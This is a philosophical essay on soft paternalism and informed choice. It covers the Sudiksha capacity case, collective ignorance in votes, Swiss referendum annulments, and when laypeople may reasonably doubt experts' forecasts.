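Munby's reasoning is most plausible when someone gives information no weight. Roberts found that Sudiksha refused to consider that her doctors might be right, which, if true, is more extreme than doubting them.

Roberts also had to find an impairment, although everyone accepted that Sudiksha had no recognised psychiatric illness. She found one in the effects of a year in intensive care, where Sudiksha had undergone painful treatment while patients died around her. The Official Solicitor, who represented Sudiksha, objected that the trust's case was circular because it used the same beliefs to show both that she could not decide and that something was wrong with her mind. Roberts replied that she had relied on Sudiksha's whole experience, including her episodes of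 acute distress. This only partly answers the objection, because Roberts's list of likely causes also includes Sudiksha's "profound inability to contemplate the reality of her prognosis".

### The 2024 reversal

Sudiksha died before any court had decided which treatment was in her best interests. Her parents appealed, and in July 2024 the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, by a barrister who appeared for the mental health charity Mind in the appeal, reproduces much of King's judgment. King found that Munby had misread the 1997 case he relied on, Re MB, in which Lady Justice Butler-Sloss said only that disbelief may indicate a lack of capacity. King held that an absence of belief "may but not inevitably will" lead a court to find that a person cannot make a decision. The Act requires an ability to understand, use and weigh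 information. Judges who also insist on belief are either repeating that requirement or applying a test that Parliament did not write.

This argument is about the wording of a statute. It does not show that a patient who disbelieves her doctors understands her situation as well as one who believes them, and Parliament could add belief to the test. By the end of the hearing, no one was arguing that patients must believe information on which there is an objectively verifiable medical consensus. The trust had argued this in writing, but during the hearing its barrister claimed only that a patient who disbelieves such information *may* be unable to understand or weigh it, which the Official Solicitor and Mind already accepted.

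King also held that Roberts had not given sufficient reasons for disagreeing with both psychiatrists. Sudiksha was conscious, had no identifiable mental illness and had her family's full support. King wrote that once belief was no longer essential to capacity, it would take "a great deal" to displace the presumption that such a person has capacity.

King did not decide whether Sudiksha would have failed the correct test, because Roberts's treatment of the psychiatrists' evidence made that unnecessary. Wheeler's note for hospital staff, *Testing mental capacity*, quotes King's closing statement that Sudiksha had capacity. But King explains earlier in the judgment that the Act's presumption of capacity applied once she had set Roberts's ruling aside.

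King also gave no general method for recognising when disbelief shows incapacity, beyond applying the words of the Act. She did describe two clear cases, in a passage that the law firm Mills & Reeve quotes. A delusional belief would amount to an impairment of mind, but a decision that many older or more experienced people thought thoroughly unwise would not on its own.

Dr Mynors-Wallis thought that Sudiksha's belief was false but not a delusion. She spent all her time with three relatives who believed that the doctors had sometimes been wrong and that the treatment might work, and he called her view "rational and logical" in that setting. His assessment is good evidence that she was not mentally ill, but weaker evidence that she was well informed, because her family's agreement did not make the belief better supported.

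### Having capacity and being informed

Viggers, in *The functional test for capacity*, takes a practical lesson from the appeal, which is that a patient's disbelief may have a rational basis and practitioners need to explore it. Later courts have cited King's judgment for its general account of how to assess capacity, in cases about hospital discharge and sexual relations. The Court of Protection returned to disbelief in February 2025, in CT v Lambeth. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* (2025) calls that decision "in many ways the companion piece" to the appeal, and reads the appeal as forbidding courts from using disbelief as a shortcut to a finding of incapacity.

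This leaves the soft paternalist's question partly open, because a person can have capacity without being informed. A patient whose doctor never mentioned a serious risk may well have capacity, since she is able to understand the risk, but her choice is not informed. Unlike Feinberg, the Act also requires an impairment of mind or brain. Roe is presumably healthy and articulate, so an English court would have no ground for finding that he lacked capacity, however wrong he was about the drug, though Feinberg would still call his choice less than voluntary.

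The requirement of an impairment therefore protects sceptics who have none, even when a judge thinks they have failed to understand. Mental Capacity Law and Policy notes that Ireland has dropped this requirement from its capacity law. Without it, a court that required patients to believe the expert could find any stubborn patient incapable.

Having capacity doesn't entitle a patient to whatever she asks for. Wilkinson, Moore and Wellesley, in *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors*, say that Sudiksha kept the right to choose, at least among treatments that were available and appropriate. Similarly, Dr Doe could accept that Roe is able to decide for himself and still decline to write the prescription.

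### Unable to believe, or unwilling?

Wilkinson and his co-authors, who work in medical ethics, suggest that whether disbelief should count against someone depends on whether they cannot believe the information or can but choose not to. They imagine a traveller with delusions of persecution who thinks his map is a fake and everyone who gives him directions is an impostor. He arguably lacks the capacity to decide. A vaccine sceptic, however, may reject what every health professional tells him and still be able to decide whether to have a vaccine.

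This seems roughly right, but "choose" is a strange word, because most people can't believe things at will. Someone offered a fortune to believe that Paris is in Spain could only pretend, and the vaccine sceptic probably can't decide to trust doctors. A better test might be whether any evidence would change his mind. If he can say what would persuade him, he is still using information, perhaps badly. If nothing would, more information can't help him, and his disbelief is closer to the traveller's delusion. This test may be too strict, since many sane people hold religious or political convictions that no evidence would shift.

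It is unclear whether Sudiksha's disbelief was reasoned disagreement or ignorance. She had a reason for her view, having survived when her doctors expected her to die, and Dr Mynors-Wallis found that she could follow a discussion of the treatment's prospects. But Roberts found that she would not discuss palliative care with her lead doctor at all.

Wilkinson and colleagues also argue that people's values shape what they believe. They regard Sudiksha's beliefs as an expression of her autonomy, not a threat to it, because those beliefs grew out of her desire to survive. But a man who badly wants to cross Mill's unsafe bridge may persuade himself that it is sound, and his belief will then keep him from reaching the other side. Sudiksha's disbelief did not defeat her wish in this way, because nobody could offer her a cure. It may have made her last weeks less comfortable, but it probably did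 not cause her death.

Her disbelief may not have affected her choice. If she thought any chance was better than none, she might have refused palliative care just as firmly at odds of one in a hundred as at one in two. Stone suggests in Dignity in Care that she may have given the prognosis no weight, which is not the same as thinking it false. He quotes an earlier judge, whom King also quotes, as holding that once a person can weigh information, how much weight to give it is up to her.

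On that reading, Sudiksha resembles the Roe who accepts the risk for the pleasure. The family's remark does not prove this, because people who expect even odds can easily say they would settle for less. The direct way to find out would have been to ask her what she would want if the chance were one in a hundred. A doctor can ask a patient this without first persuading her that the chance is that low.

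### The patients who agree

Wilkinson and colleagues observe that people only really notice the ethical importance of autonomy when a patient goes against medical advice. *Lethal paternalism*, a press release about the 2023 ruling in Sudiksha's case, objects that her disagreement with her doctors was "itself being treated as a sign" that her capacity was impaired.

The dates give this some support. Sudiksha had been in intensive care for about eight months when the team was recommending palliative care, and on 12 April the trust asked the court for permission to assess her capacity. But a decision about whether to limit dialysis is far graver than most of a patient's day-to-day decisions, which could explain the timing equally well.

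Suppose that 900 patients accept the same advice and 100 refuse it, and that one in ten of those who accept and three in ten of those who refuse have not understood it. A doctor who questions only the patients who refuse will find 30 who have not understood and miss 90. Her policy fails if she wants every patient to make an informed choice, but it makes more sense if she wants to prevent harm, because patients who follow good advice without understanding it will mostly do well.

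Soft paternalists can defend the doctor's policy, because they permit interference only when a choice is both defective and dangerous. Feinberg, for example, would let a drunk walk home along a safe street. Examining dangerous choices more closely is acceptable, as long as consent to a dangerous operation gets the same attention as refusal of a safe one.

A standard of understanding is harder to defend when only some patients have to worry about meeting it. Under Roberts's rule, a patient who believed her prognosis could refuse palliative care and still be judged to have capacity, but one who doubted it could not, however well she understood it. A patient who trusted her doctors without understanding them would meet the belief requirement automatically. She might still fail the rest of the test, but only if someone thought to give it to her.

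### Does a false belief make a choice less one's own?

Feinberg assumes that if Roe is wrong about the drug, his decision to take it is not fully his own. Many bioethicists agree that false beliefs make people less autonomous. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, calls this the Standard View and rejects it.

There is an attractive argument for the Standard View. In an example that Taylor takes from Tom Dougherty, Courtney refuses to store anything that a dictator once owned. She agrees to store her friend Candace's antique skis, and neither of them knows that Stalin once owned them. His ownership is a "deal-breaker", a fact that would have changed Courtney's decision. A defender of the view can follow Sarah Buss and say that Courtney authorised herself to store skis that no dictator had owned, so she never authorised what she is actually doing. Feinberg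 could say much the same about the man with arsenic on his eggs.

Taylor's counterexample is Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knows raccoons only from Disney cartoons, and thinks they are a few inches long. When he meets ordinary raccoons in America, he is frightened and calls the police to report monsters. On the Standard View, Seamus was not fully self-directed when he made the call, because raccoons really are as big as the ones he saw. Taylor finds this absurd. He argues that facts about raccoons cannot settle whether Seamus directs his own actions, because that is a question about Seamus.

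He also appeals to religious disagreement. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids blood transfusions, and Catholics believe that it does not. At least one group is presumably mistaken, but members of both seem able to decide autonomously whether to have a transfusion. By the same reasoning, Sudiksha's choice was autonomous even if her doctors were right.

Taylor thinks that a doctor who lies to get a patient to take a drug reduces the patient's autonomy, because the doctor then directs the decision. He also thinks that ignorance and false belief can undermine a patient's consent, which requires more knowledge than autonomy does. So he does not conclude that doctors may withhold information from patients.

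Taylor's own account of lying suggests a reply to him. He compares a doctor who knowingly gives a patient false information about side effects with a doctor who gives the same information in good faith. He thinks only the patient who was lied to loses autonomy, although both patients hear the same words and believe the same things. So he accepts that facts outside a person can affect her autonomy. He can answer that a liar takes over someone's decision and a raccoon does not. That answer explains why deception is a special wrong, but it doesn't explain why honest mistakes should make no difference to autonomy.

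People direct themselves towards something, and whether they are on course depends partly on where it is. A pilot with a faulty compass controls the plane herself, but she isn't flying where she means to go. Likewise, on the Standard View, whether Seamus is self-directed depends on whether his beliefs about raccoons match the facts, not on the facts alone.

The arsenic case is also a problem for Taylor. Surely anyone may knock the plate away from the man at breakfast, but if he is acting autonomously, concern for his autonomy gives nobody a reason to do so. Taylor can't easily appeal to consent either, because a man doesn't need his own consent to eat his eggs. Perhaps the reason to intervene is just that he doesn't want to die. A soft paternalist could accept that reason and stop appealing to autonomy, but she would still have to establish that the powder is arsenic.

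Suppose doctors tell two patients, Anna and Beth, that they have weeks to live. Both understand the forecast but don't believe it. Anna dies within the month, while Beth, whose doctors misread a scan, lives for another ten years. On the Standard View, only Anna chose on the basis of a false belief, but nobody could have known on the day they chose which of them was wrong. Anyone who wanted to overrule them that day could have relied only on how often such doctors are right.

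## Can a whole people be ignorant in the way a person can?

Unlike a patient, who either took in her doctor's warning or did not, an electorate can include some voters who missed a warning and others who read it carefully. A soft paternalist therefore has to decide how many voters must be ignorant, and whether it matters which ones, before she can call a people's choice uninformed.

### An electorate of 100

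Suppose the town on the flood plain has 100 voters, who vote 52 to 48 to build despite the hydrologists' warning. Of the 52, 10 never heard the warning, 22 doubt the forecast, and 20 believe it but think building is worth the risk. The 48 who vote against building believe the forecast and think the risk is too high. The doubters and the unwarned voters would also think the risk too high if they believed the forecast.

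The ten unwarned voters decided the result. Without their votes, the scheme would have lost by 48 to 42, and if three of them had voted the other way, it would have lost by 51 to 49. Yet 42 of the 52 people who voted to build had heard the hydrologists and had some reason for going ahead, so it would be odd to call the majority ignorant.

Nobody can be sure how the ten would have voted if someone had warned them, since some might have doubted the forecast after hearing it. Among the 70 informed voters who share the hydrologists' view of the costs, 22, or a little under a third, doubt the forecast. If the ten are similar, about three would still vote for the scheme and seven would switch, so it would lose 55 to 45. It would keep its majority only if at least nine of the ten still voted for it.

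Ignorance therefore probably changed the outcome, although it accounts for only about a fifth of the votes to build. If the town had voted 62 to 38 with the same ten unwarned voters, their ignorance would have made no difference to the result. A missing fact matters to one person's choice if knowing it would have changed her mind. In a vote, knowing it must also have changed the result, which depends on the margin as well as on what voters knew.

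The obvious remedy is to inform the ten and vote again, which leaves the other 42 free to vote as they did before. A veto is harder to justify, but Feinberg defended a similar measure, a law requiring people to wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. According to Arneson, Feinberg argued that some walkers would never think about the danger. If the law exists to protect them, the restriction on walkers who would knowingly take the risk is only a side effect.

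The same argument is weaker for vetoing the town's scheme for the sake of the ten, because wearing a red jacket barely inconveniences a walker, whereas the veto takes the riverside away from 20 people who knowingly chose it. Arneson doubts the argument even for walkers. He thinks the law would be sensible even if every walker knew the danger, which suggests that its real justification is paternalistic.

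### Majorities that contradict each other

The same voters can also look confused. Sixty-eight of them believe the forecast, and 80 think the town should heed the warning if the forecast is right, but only 48 hold both views.

| Voters | Number | Believe the forecast? | Would heed it if it were right? | Vote to heed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the warning | 48 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never heard it | 10 | No | Yes | No |
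| Doubt the forecast | 22 | No | Yes | No |
| Weigh the costs differently | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| Total saying yes | | 68 | 80 | 48 |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2001) proved that the problem is general. When questions are logically connected like these, no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each voter, counts all voters equally, and settles every question in the same way, using only people's opinions on that question.

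If one person held all three majority views, she would believe the forecast, think that such a risk was not worth taking, and take it anyway. A soft paternalist would have good reason to stop her and ask what she was doing. But all 100 voters in the town are consistent. The contradiction appears only when someone adds up their answers, so it is not evidence that anyone is confused.

The town could instead vote separately on whether the forecast is right and on whether to heed it if it is. Both motions would pass, with 68 and 80 votes in favor, and commit the town to the higher ground even though 52 people oppose it. An official who wanted the town to heed the warning would prefer this ballot, and a developer would prefer a single vote on the scheme.

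The one real advantage of the double ballot is that it gives some evidence of people's reasons. However, voters who believe the forecast and still want the riverside would now do best to vote that it is wrong. If 19 of those 20 did so, the forecast would lose by 51 to 49, even though most voters believed it. Economists call a voting rule manipulable when people can gain by misstating their views, as List explains in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*.

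### What "the people" believed

After a referendum like this one, commentators might say that the people did not believe the experts. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, argues that such sentences are badly ambiguous. We naturally read "Russia believed Rasputin was evil" as being about most Russians in 1916, but "Russia believed Germany's demands would be less severe" as being about a few diplomats at the peace talks in Brest-Litovsk. It is also often unclear what share of a group must hold a belief, and whether we should count the members' conclusions or their grounds for them.

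In the flood example, a critic can point out that 32 of the 52 people who voted to build did not believe the forecast, and a defender can point out that 42 of the 52 had heard it and had a reason for their vote. No single explanation covers half of the 52, since the largest group is the 22 doubters.

Pettigrew imagines 100 people watching 100 safety tests on a batch of pencil sharpeners. Each person is unconvinced by a different test, so none of them believes the batch is safe. But for each test, the other 99 believe the batch passed. Pettigrew would say that the group believes the batch is safe. He also imagines a scientific field in which everyone accepts the same theory, half because they think it is simpler than its rival and half because they think it explains more. Each half rejects the other's reason. Here he looks only at the conclusion and says that the community believes the theory.

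He suggests that the right approach depends on why we are asking. A soft paternalist wants to know whether a choice was informed, so she needs to know the voters' grounds. The 52 disagree sharply about those grounds, because 20 think the forecast is right and 22 doubt it. Pettigrew concludes that we should stop attributing beliefs to groups. This may be too strict for ordinary conversation, but it seems good advice for anyone who wants to overturn a vote. They can say that ten voters had not heard the warning without calling "the people" ignorant.

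List is more willing to accept that some groups have beliefs of their own. In his view, an agent is anything that has beliefs about its surroundings and can act on them to pursue its goals, so a group organised to do this is an agent too. His examples include courts, companies and "especially states", but not the people who happen to be in Times Square at a particular moment. An electorate is harder to classify, because it can act by voting but has no settled way of forming a belief about a river.

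On List's account, a state might believe something that many of its citizens have never heard. If the flood office has the forecast on file and the treasury is saving for repairs, the state arguably believes the forecast, whatever the ten unwarned voters think. Officials therefore can't show that the people was informed by showing that the government was. A constitution may have a rule that a majority's vote counts as the people's decision, but it is unlikely to have one for what counts as the people's reason for that decision.

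A group can also be ignorant in a way that a person deciding alone cannot, because its members can be wrong about one another's views. List mentions a survey suggesting that, in 1968, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation. A town that votes by a show of hands might likewise reject a warning that most of its voters privately believe, because each thinks the others regard it as scaremongering and doesn't want to look timid. Repeating the forecast would not help these voters, since they already believe it, but a secret ballot or a published survey of their views might.

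### A nation's right to its delusions

Arneson's comparison between nations and persons assumes that a nation has a right to act on its "dreams and delusions", provided that it respects other nations' rights and its treaties. If nations do have this right, this counting is unnecessary, because the right protects a people even when its refusal of a warning is ignorant.

Arneson does not defend such a strong right. He uses it to show that soft paternalists have opponents on two sides, those who would protect ignorant choices and those who would override informed ones. But his example involves a foreign army, so it may show only that foreigners should not intervene.

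Mill's views on foreign policy support that narrower conclusion. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, published in 1859, the same year as *On Liberty*, he asked whether one country may impose institutions on another "as being best for the country itself", and answered that the question hardly deserved discussion. Richard Cobden, the British politician and free-trade campaigner, similarly wrote in *Nonintervention* that no state may interfere in another by force, "even to confer a benefit on it, without its own consent".

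Mill gives his reasons when he discusses whether outsiders should help a people overthrow its own rulers. He thinks outsiders can seldom be confident that intervening would be good for the people, and that a people that has not fought for its freedom is unlikely to keep it. Neither reason implies that a nation's own courts must respect its right to be wrong, or that it has such a right. Since Mill allows a free country to offer others "the moral support of its opinion", a foreign government with a better flood forecast could presumably publish it.

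Mill's second reason has some force within a country. If a court corrected every foolish vote, people would have less cause to study the next warning.

The essay also makes an ugly exception for peoples Mill calls barbarians. He denies them the protection of non-intervention and says they "have no rights as a nation" beyond a right to be made fit to become one. Mill had spent his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India. In effect, he treated whole populations as *On Liberty* treats children, and let outsiders with a stake in the answer decide which populations those were. This is a good reason to distrust a foreign power that says a people is too ignorant to choose. It doesn't show that a people never lacks information, or that its own institutions aren't allowed to do anything about it.

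### When a people's own court steps in

In 2019, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court annulled the result of a national vote held on bad information. This was the first time a nationwide vote had been annulled, according to Swissinfo's *Historic verdict could force Swiss re-vote on family tax breaks*. In February 2016, voters had narrowly rejected a proposal to stop taxing married couples more heavily than unmarried ones, with 49.2 per cent in favour (Kennedy 2019, *Swiss court overturns result of 2016 marriage tax referendum over misleading claims*). The government had told them that about 80,000 two-income couples were affected, when the number was about 454,000.

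The court did not grant the tax breaks, and it allowed for another vote, so it would be strange to say that it had violated Switzerland's self-determination.

The judges also avoided the problem of group belief. In a later ruling, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (2024) explained that judges look at the information generally available before a vote and need not find out what any particular voter knew. To reopen a result long afterwards, they must find an irregularity that was serious and could have had a massive influence on the vote and its outcome.

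The 2024 case concerned a forecast of state pension spending. In September 2022 the Swiss had approved a higher pension age for women with 50.5 per cent of the vote. The margin was 31,195 votes, so about 15,600 people could have reversed the result by switching sides. The government had warned that the state pension would need about 18.5 billion francs more over the next ten years. In August 2024 officials announced that their projections of pension spending had been too high, by about 4 billion francs for the year 2033. In September they lowered their estimate of the error to 2.5 billion, on new projected spending of about 69 billion. The Greens and the Social Democratic women's organisation asked the court to annul the vote.

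The judges unanimously refused to annul the vote. They left open whether the error was serious, but held that it was not large enough to justify an annulment, which would also have caused too much legal uncertainty because the reform was already in force. They contrasted the case with the 2016 vote, in which the government had presented as established fact a poor estimate that was off by a factor of more than five. The Swiss Times' *Speaker requests dismissal of appeal against AHV vote* (2024) reports that one judge remarked during the deliberations that pension forecasts are always inexact. The scale of the mistake was also open to dispute. Töny (2024) reports that an outside inquiry concluded that the formulas were not wrong, but that officials had built them into the model without enough methodological care.

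In this case, voters who relied on the official pension forecast had the wrong figure, and someone who thought it too pessimistic would have been closer to the truth. If relying on an inexact forecast does not make voters uninformed, it is hard to see why doubting one automatically should. The ruling supports this only indirectly, because the judges were considering whether the government had informed people properly, and they gave great weight to the stability of the law.

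Swiss law requires the government to tell voters when an estimate is significantly uncertain. Before a 2008 vote on company taxes, the government predicted how much revenue would be lost without explaining that it could not estimate an important part of the loss. The total loss turned out to be ten times as large as predicted. In 2011 the court called the failure to inform voters a serious error, but the vote stood.

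None of these rulings is clearly paternalistic. When the court annulled the 2016 vote, it protected voters from their government's mistake, much as a lawyer might protect a patient whose doctor had given her the wrong facts. A soft paternalist court would also have to annul votes when the official booklet was accurate but too few people had read it. Even the power to annul votes over government mistakes has had little practical effect. By the end of 2024 Switzerland had never repeated a referendum, according to The Swiss Times' *Voting complaints have no chance before the Federal Supreme Court* (2024).

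### The people who did not choose

Like the outvoted 48, the town's children and people not yet born did not choose the scheme and will suffer if the river floods, so an official could protect them too without paternalism.

Perhaps the 48 accepted the risk in a weak sense, by taking part in a vote whose result they expected to follow. Someone who hears the forecast and buys one of the new houses has chosen the risk, but children who grow up in the town have done neither. In Feinberg's view, as Arneson explains it, a person may make choices that her older self will regret, such as taking up smoking even though she knows that older smokers often wish they had never started. But the smoker and her older self are the same person, whereas the town's voters and the people who live there in sixty years will mostly be different people.

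An official who objects on behalf of these people does not have to show that anyone was ignorant. He can accept that all 52 knew what they were doing and still say they had no right to do it to the others. Soft paternalism then applies only to the harm the 52 bring on themselves, which may be a small part of the total harm when the decision affects a whole town.

The official still needs a good forecast, and he has to consider what the town would give up by acting on it. If the town spends 30 units on moving uphill, it cannot spend them on its schools. Nearly every public decision affects children, so if that were always enough for a veto, voters would have almost nothing left to decide. We generally let adults choose for the young within limits, and the case for overriding them is presumably strongest when their choice risks a disaster that the young could not undo.

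### Who would be interfering?

Whether anyone may overrule the town also depends on who would do it. The town's own officials have the best claim, especially if they can only delay a decision, because voters can change the laws they act under and remove many of them from office. But officials may also have their own interests. For example, a planning agency has a reason to find the public ignorant if doing so gives it more power.

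A foreign government has a much weaker case for overriding the town, because the town cannot vote it out and its own land will not be flooded if it is wrong. Mill and Cobden would let such a government advise the town but not use force to save it.

Interference by an AI system that forecasts floods could be domestic or foreign. List's definition of an agent does not require a living body, so a sufficiently sophisticated system might count as an agent. But it probably matters more to the town who gave the system its authority. Suppose the council passes a law that suspends building permits whenever the system's flood forecast rises above 30 per cent. The interference then comes from the council, and the town can repeal the law. If a foreign company runs the system and uses it to block permits without the town's consent, the objections to foreign interference apply almost unchanged.

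Mill worried that outsiders cannot know what is good for a people. Better data would answer only part of that worry, because an accurate flood forecast does not show what the riverside is worth to those who live there. A system would also have conflicting roles if it both made the forecast and ruled on whether the people who rejected it were informed. In the Swiss pension case, a government office made the forecast and a separate court decided whether the vote should stand.

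## When is it reasonable to doubt an expert's forecast?

Doubting an expert's forecast is reasonable when there is evidence that she is unreliable or that her method doesn't fit the case. Laypeople can rarely check the forecast itself. Most voters in the flood example cannot tell a good model of the river from a bad one, so they have to judge the hydrologists.

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) discusses a harder version of this problem, in which two experts contradict each other and a novice must decide which to trust. The novice has no opinions on the subject that she is confident enough to use, and no time to become an expert. Goldman suggests that she consider the experts' arguments, credentials, interests, and track records, and whether other experts agree with them. The same evidence can help a voter who has heard only one forecast decide how far to believe it.

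### Arguments and credentials

A novice cannot check many of an expert's claims, such as how fast the soil upstream absorbs rain. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns against relying on quick and fluent answers, which a well-coached witness can also give. Suppose someone at a public meeting says the flood forecast ignores the new dam. A voter has less reason to doubt the hydrologists if they explain how they allowed for it, even if she can't follow the calculation, and more reason to doubt them if they change the subject.

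Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. A university awards a degree when its experts are satisfied that the student has learned the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field that grants it. A diploma in astrology, for example, shows mainly that other astrologers approve of the holder's training.

### Counting experts

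When five agencies all predict a flood, how much more convincing they are than one depends on how they reached their predictions, as Goldman shows. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no support to his view, however many of them there are.

Suppose an agency issues a warning before 80 per cent of floods, and also in 20 per cent of the cases where no flood comes. Its warning is four times as likely if a flood is coming. A voter who starts from a base rate of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, should multiply those odds by four. That gives 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. For two warnings, X and Y, the number to multiply by is

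[P(X | flood) / P(X | no flood)] × [P(Y | X, flood) / P(Y | X, no flood)].

If a second agency has the same record and works independently, the second fraction is also four, and the chance of a flood rises to 64 per cent. If the second agency copies the first agency's warning, it does so whether or not a flood is coming, so the second fraction is one and the chance stays at 31 per cent. Goldman points out that the second agency need not copy the first every time for this to happen. It only has to be as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

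In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not always true. One possible exception is a follower who carefully compared several gurus before choosing one, since her choice is some evidence that the guru she chose is worth following.

Forecasts from agencies that use the same rainfall records and the same model of the river are only partly independent. A voter may reasonably give five such forecasts less weight than five fully independent ones. But she should apply the same rule to the sceptics. If three of her neighbours doubt the forecast and all read the same newspaper column, she should count their doubts as about one opinion.

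### Money and track records

Experts may also have a reason to prefer one answer. Goldman cites research on reports about new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, but a reader who knew only who had paid for each report would be right to be more cautious about the ones the companies sponsored. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. Researchers competing for grants may all exaggerate how strong their evidence is, and a novice who seeks a second opinion will then hear the same exaggeration.

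Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, hardly anyone could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice who doesn't understand her methods can still infer that she knows something. The novice can then extend some trust to people the astronomer trains or vouches for. However, Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's record, and a juror, for example, cannot leave the court to look for one.

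A record of probability forecasts takes longer to judge, because a 40 per cent chance of flooding is compatible with either a flood or a dry decade. Suppose the hydrologists gave 20 other towns a 40 per cent chance of flooding, and 8 of them flooded. Their forecasts implied about 8 floods, whereas a base rate of 10 per cent implied about 2. A voter who knows this and still puts her own town's risk at 10 per cent needs some reason to think it is unlike the other 20. If only 2 had flooded, she would have good grounds for doubt. But when each forecast covers thirty years, the hydrologists may retire before anyone can count the floods. Weather forecasters and AI systems that answer many short-range questions can build up a record within months, but success in forecasting tomorrow's rain is only weak evidence of success in forecasting the next thirty years.

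### Should an expert's belief replace one's own?

Suppose a voter accepts that the hydrologists know far more than she does about the river. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski would say that the voter should believe what they believe. Lackey (2018) describes this "preemption" view and rejects it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. According to Zagzebski, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her own reasons, so she doesn't weigh it against them. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry, but she doesn't count that as a reason to keep going.

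The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose I am wrong more often than an authority, and I respond by giving her opinion some extra weight. I will still overrule her sometimes, and in those cases I will make mistakes at my old rate. I can become as reliable as she is only by deferring every time. Zagzebski cites an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to predict green every time, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. People predict green about three-quarters of the time, so if the order is random they will be right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

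Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, applies the view to degrees of belief. Strictly, any difference between the expert's probability and the layperson's counts as a disagreement, and the layperson should adopt the expert's figure. A voter who hears an expert forecast of 40 per cent therefore makes a mistake by settling on 25, or even on 38.

Lackey thinks experts are advisers whose testimony should be weighed with all the other evidence, as jurors weigh what expert witnesses say. She replies to Raz that some policies would do better than always deferring, such as deferring unless the expert's claim is highly doubtful. Zagzebski accepts that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may stop regarding him as an authority. But Lackey argues that the patient has to compare the advice with what she already knows to see that it is absurd, and preemption was meant to rule out that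 kind of weighing.

Jäger adds that laypeople sometimes have good reasons that the expert lacks. He retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a student pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. Bocheński was probably wise to follow him, but it would have been foolish if Bocheński had just heard of a storm on the new route and the instructor had not.

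Defenders of preemption reply that an expert has no authority over a question that a layperson can settle equally well. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, anyone can look up and check. Jäger finds this reply odd, because the astronomer would then lose her authority over the question even if the comet appears as she predicted.

Lackey seems to have the stronger argument, but it does not excuse every doubter. Some of the voters discussed earlier averaged the hydrologists' 40 per cent with a base rate of 10 per cent. The hydrologists presumably knew the base rate and had already taken it into account, so averaging it in again counts it twice. To justify an estimate of 25 per cent, a voter needs evidence that the hydrologists lacked, or some reason to distrust them.

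Zagzebski's view also leaves more room for doubt than it first seems to. She thinks an authority's claim on a person depends on that person's conscientious judgement that she will do better by following the authority. A voter who has considered the hydrologists' record and concluded that their forecasts are no better than the base rate has made no such judgement, so preemption doesn't require her to defer. The two views disagree mainly about a voter who trusts the hydrologists and still lowers their figure. Even if Zagzebski is right that this voter is irrational, the voter has understood the warning.

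### How careful people come to disagree

The political philosopher John Rawls used what he called the "burdens of judgment" to explain why people who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree about how to live. The evidence on a question may be complex and conflicting, and people who agree about what is relevant may weigh it differently. Many concepts are vague and have hard cases. People also assess evidence in light of their whole life experience, which differs from person to person.

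Rawls was chiefly concerned with moral and religious disagreement, and *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* describes the burdens as reasons people hold different conceptions of the good. But these four burdens can affect forecasts too. Two voters may agree that the old parish record of a flood and the new dam both matter, but disagree about which matters more. One may have watched officials underestimate a previous flood, while the other remembers an unnecessary evacuation.

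The burdens explain how people can disagree without anyone being stupid or dishonest. They don't show that both sides are equally likely to be right, and a hydrologist who has studied forty rivers has usually learned more about floods than a resident who has lived beside one. Althorpe, writing about Rawls's point on experience, argues that people who disagree may not be in symmetrical positions, and that some of what they know may be impossible to communicate. This could favour the resident as well as the hydrologist, because the resident may know which fields stay wet in summer without being able to say how she knows.

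Edenberg (2025), in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, distinguishes two questions about disagreement. Epistemologists ask how it should affect a person's beliefs, while Rawls asks what it means for justice and legitimacy. A voter might be wrong to doubt the hydrologists and still have a strong complaint if they imposed their view on her.

### Knowing better and being in charge

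The American philosopher David Estlund makes that complaint more precise in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), where he attacks the inference from "I'm right about what the law should be" to "I should rule". His reply is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, he says, we would have to settle whether Catholicism is true before we could know whether Catholics had a right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund makes the same point about medicine, where a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent and not from her expertise.

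Estlund also argues that reasonable people may dispute who the experts are. The economist Bryan Caplan thought economically educated voters made better decisions. Estlund replies that educated people might share some other trait that distorts their moral judgement more than their education improves it. Researchers know to check for race, class, gender and religion, but there may be traits nobody has thought of. He claims only that a citizen could reasonably suspect this, not that there is strong evidence for it, and he thinks that is enough to stop the educated from claiming authority over her.

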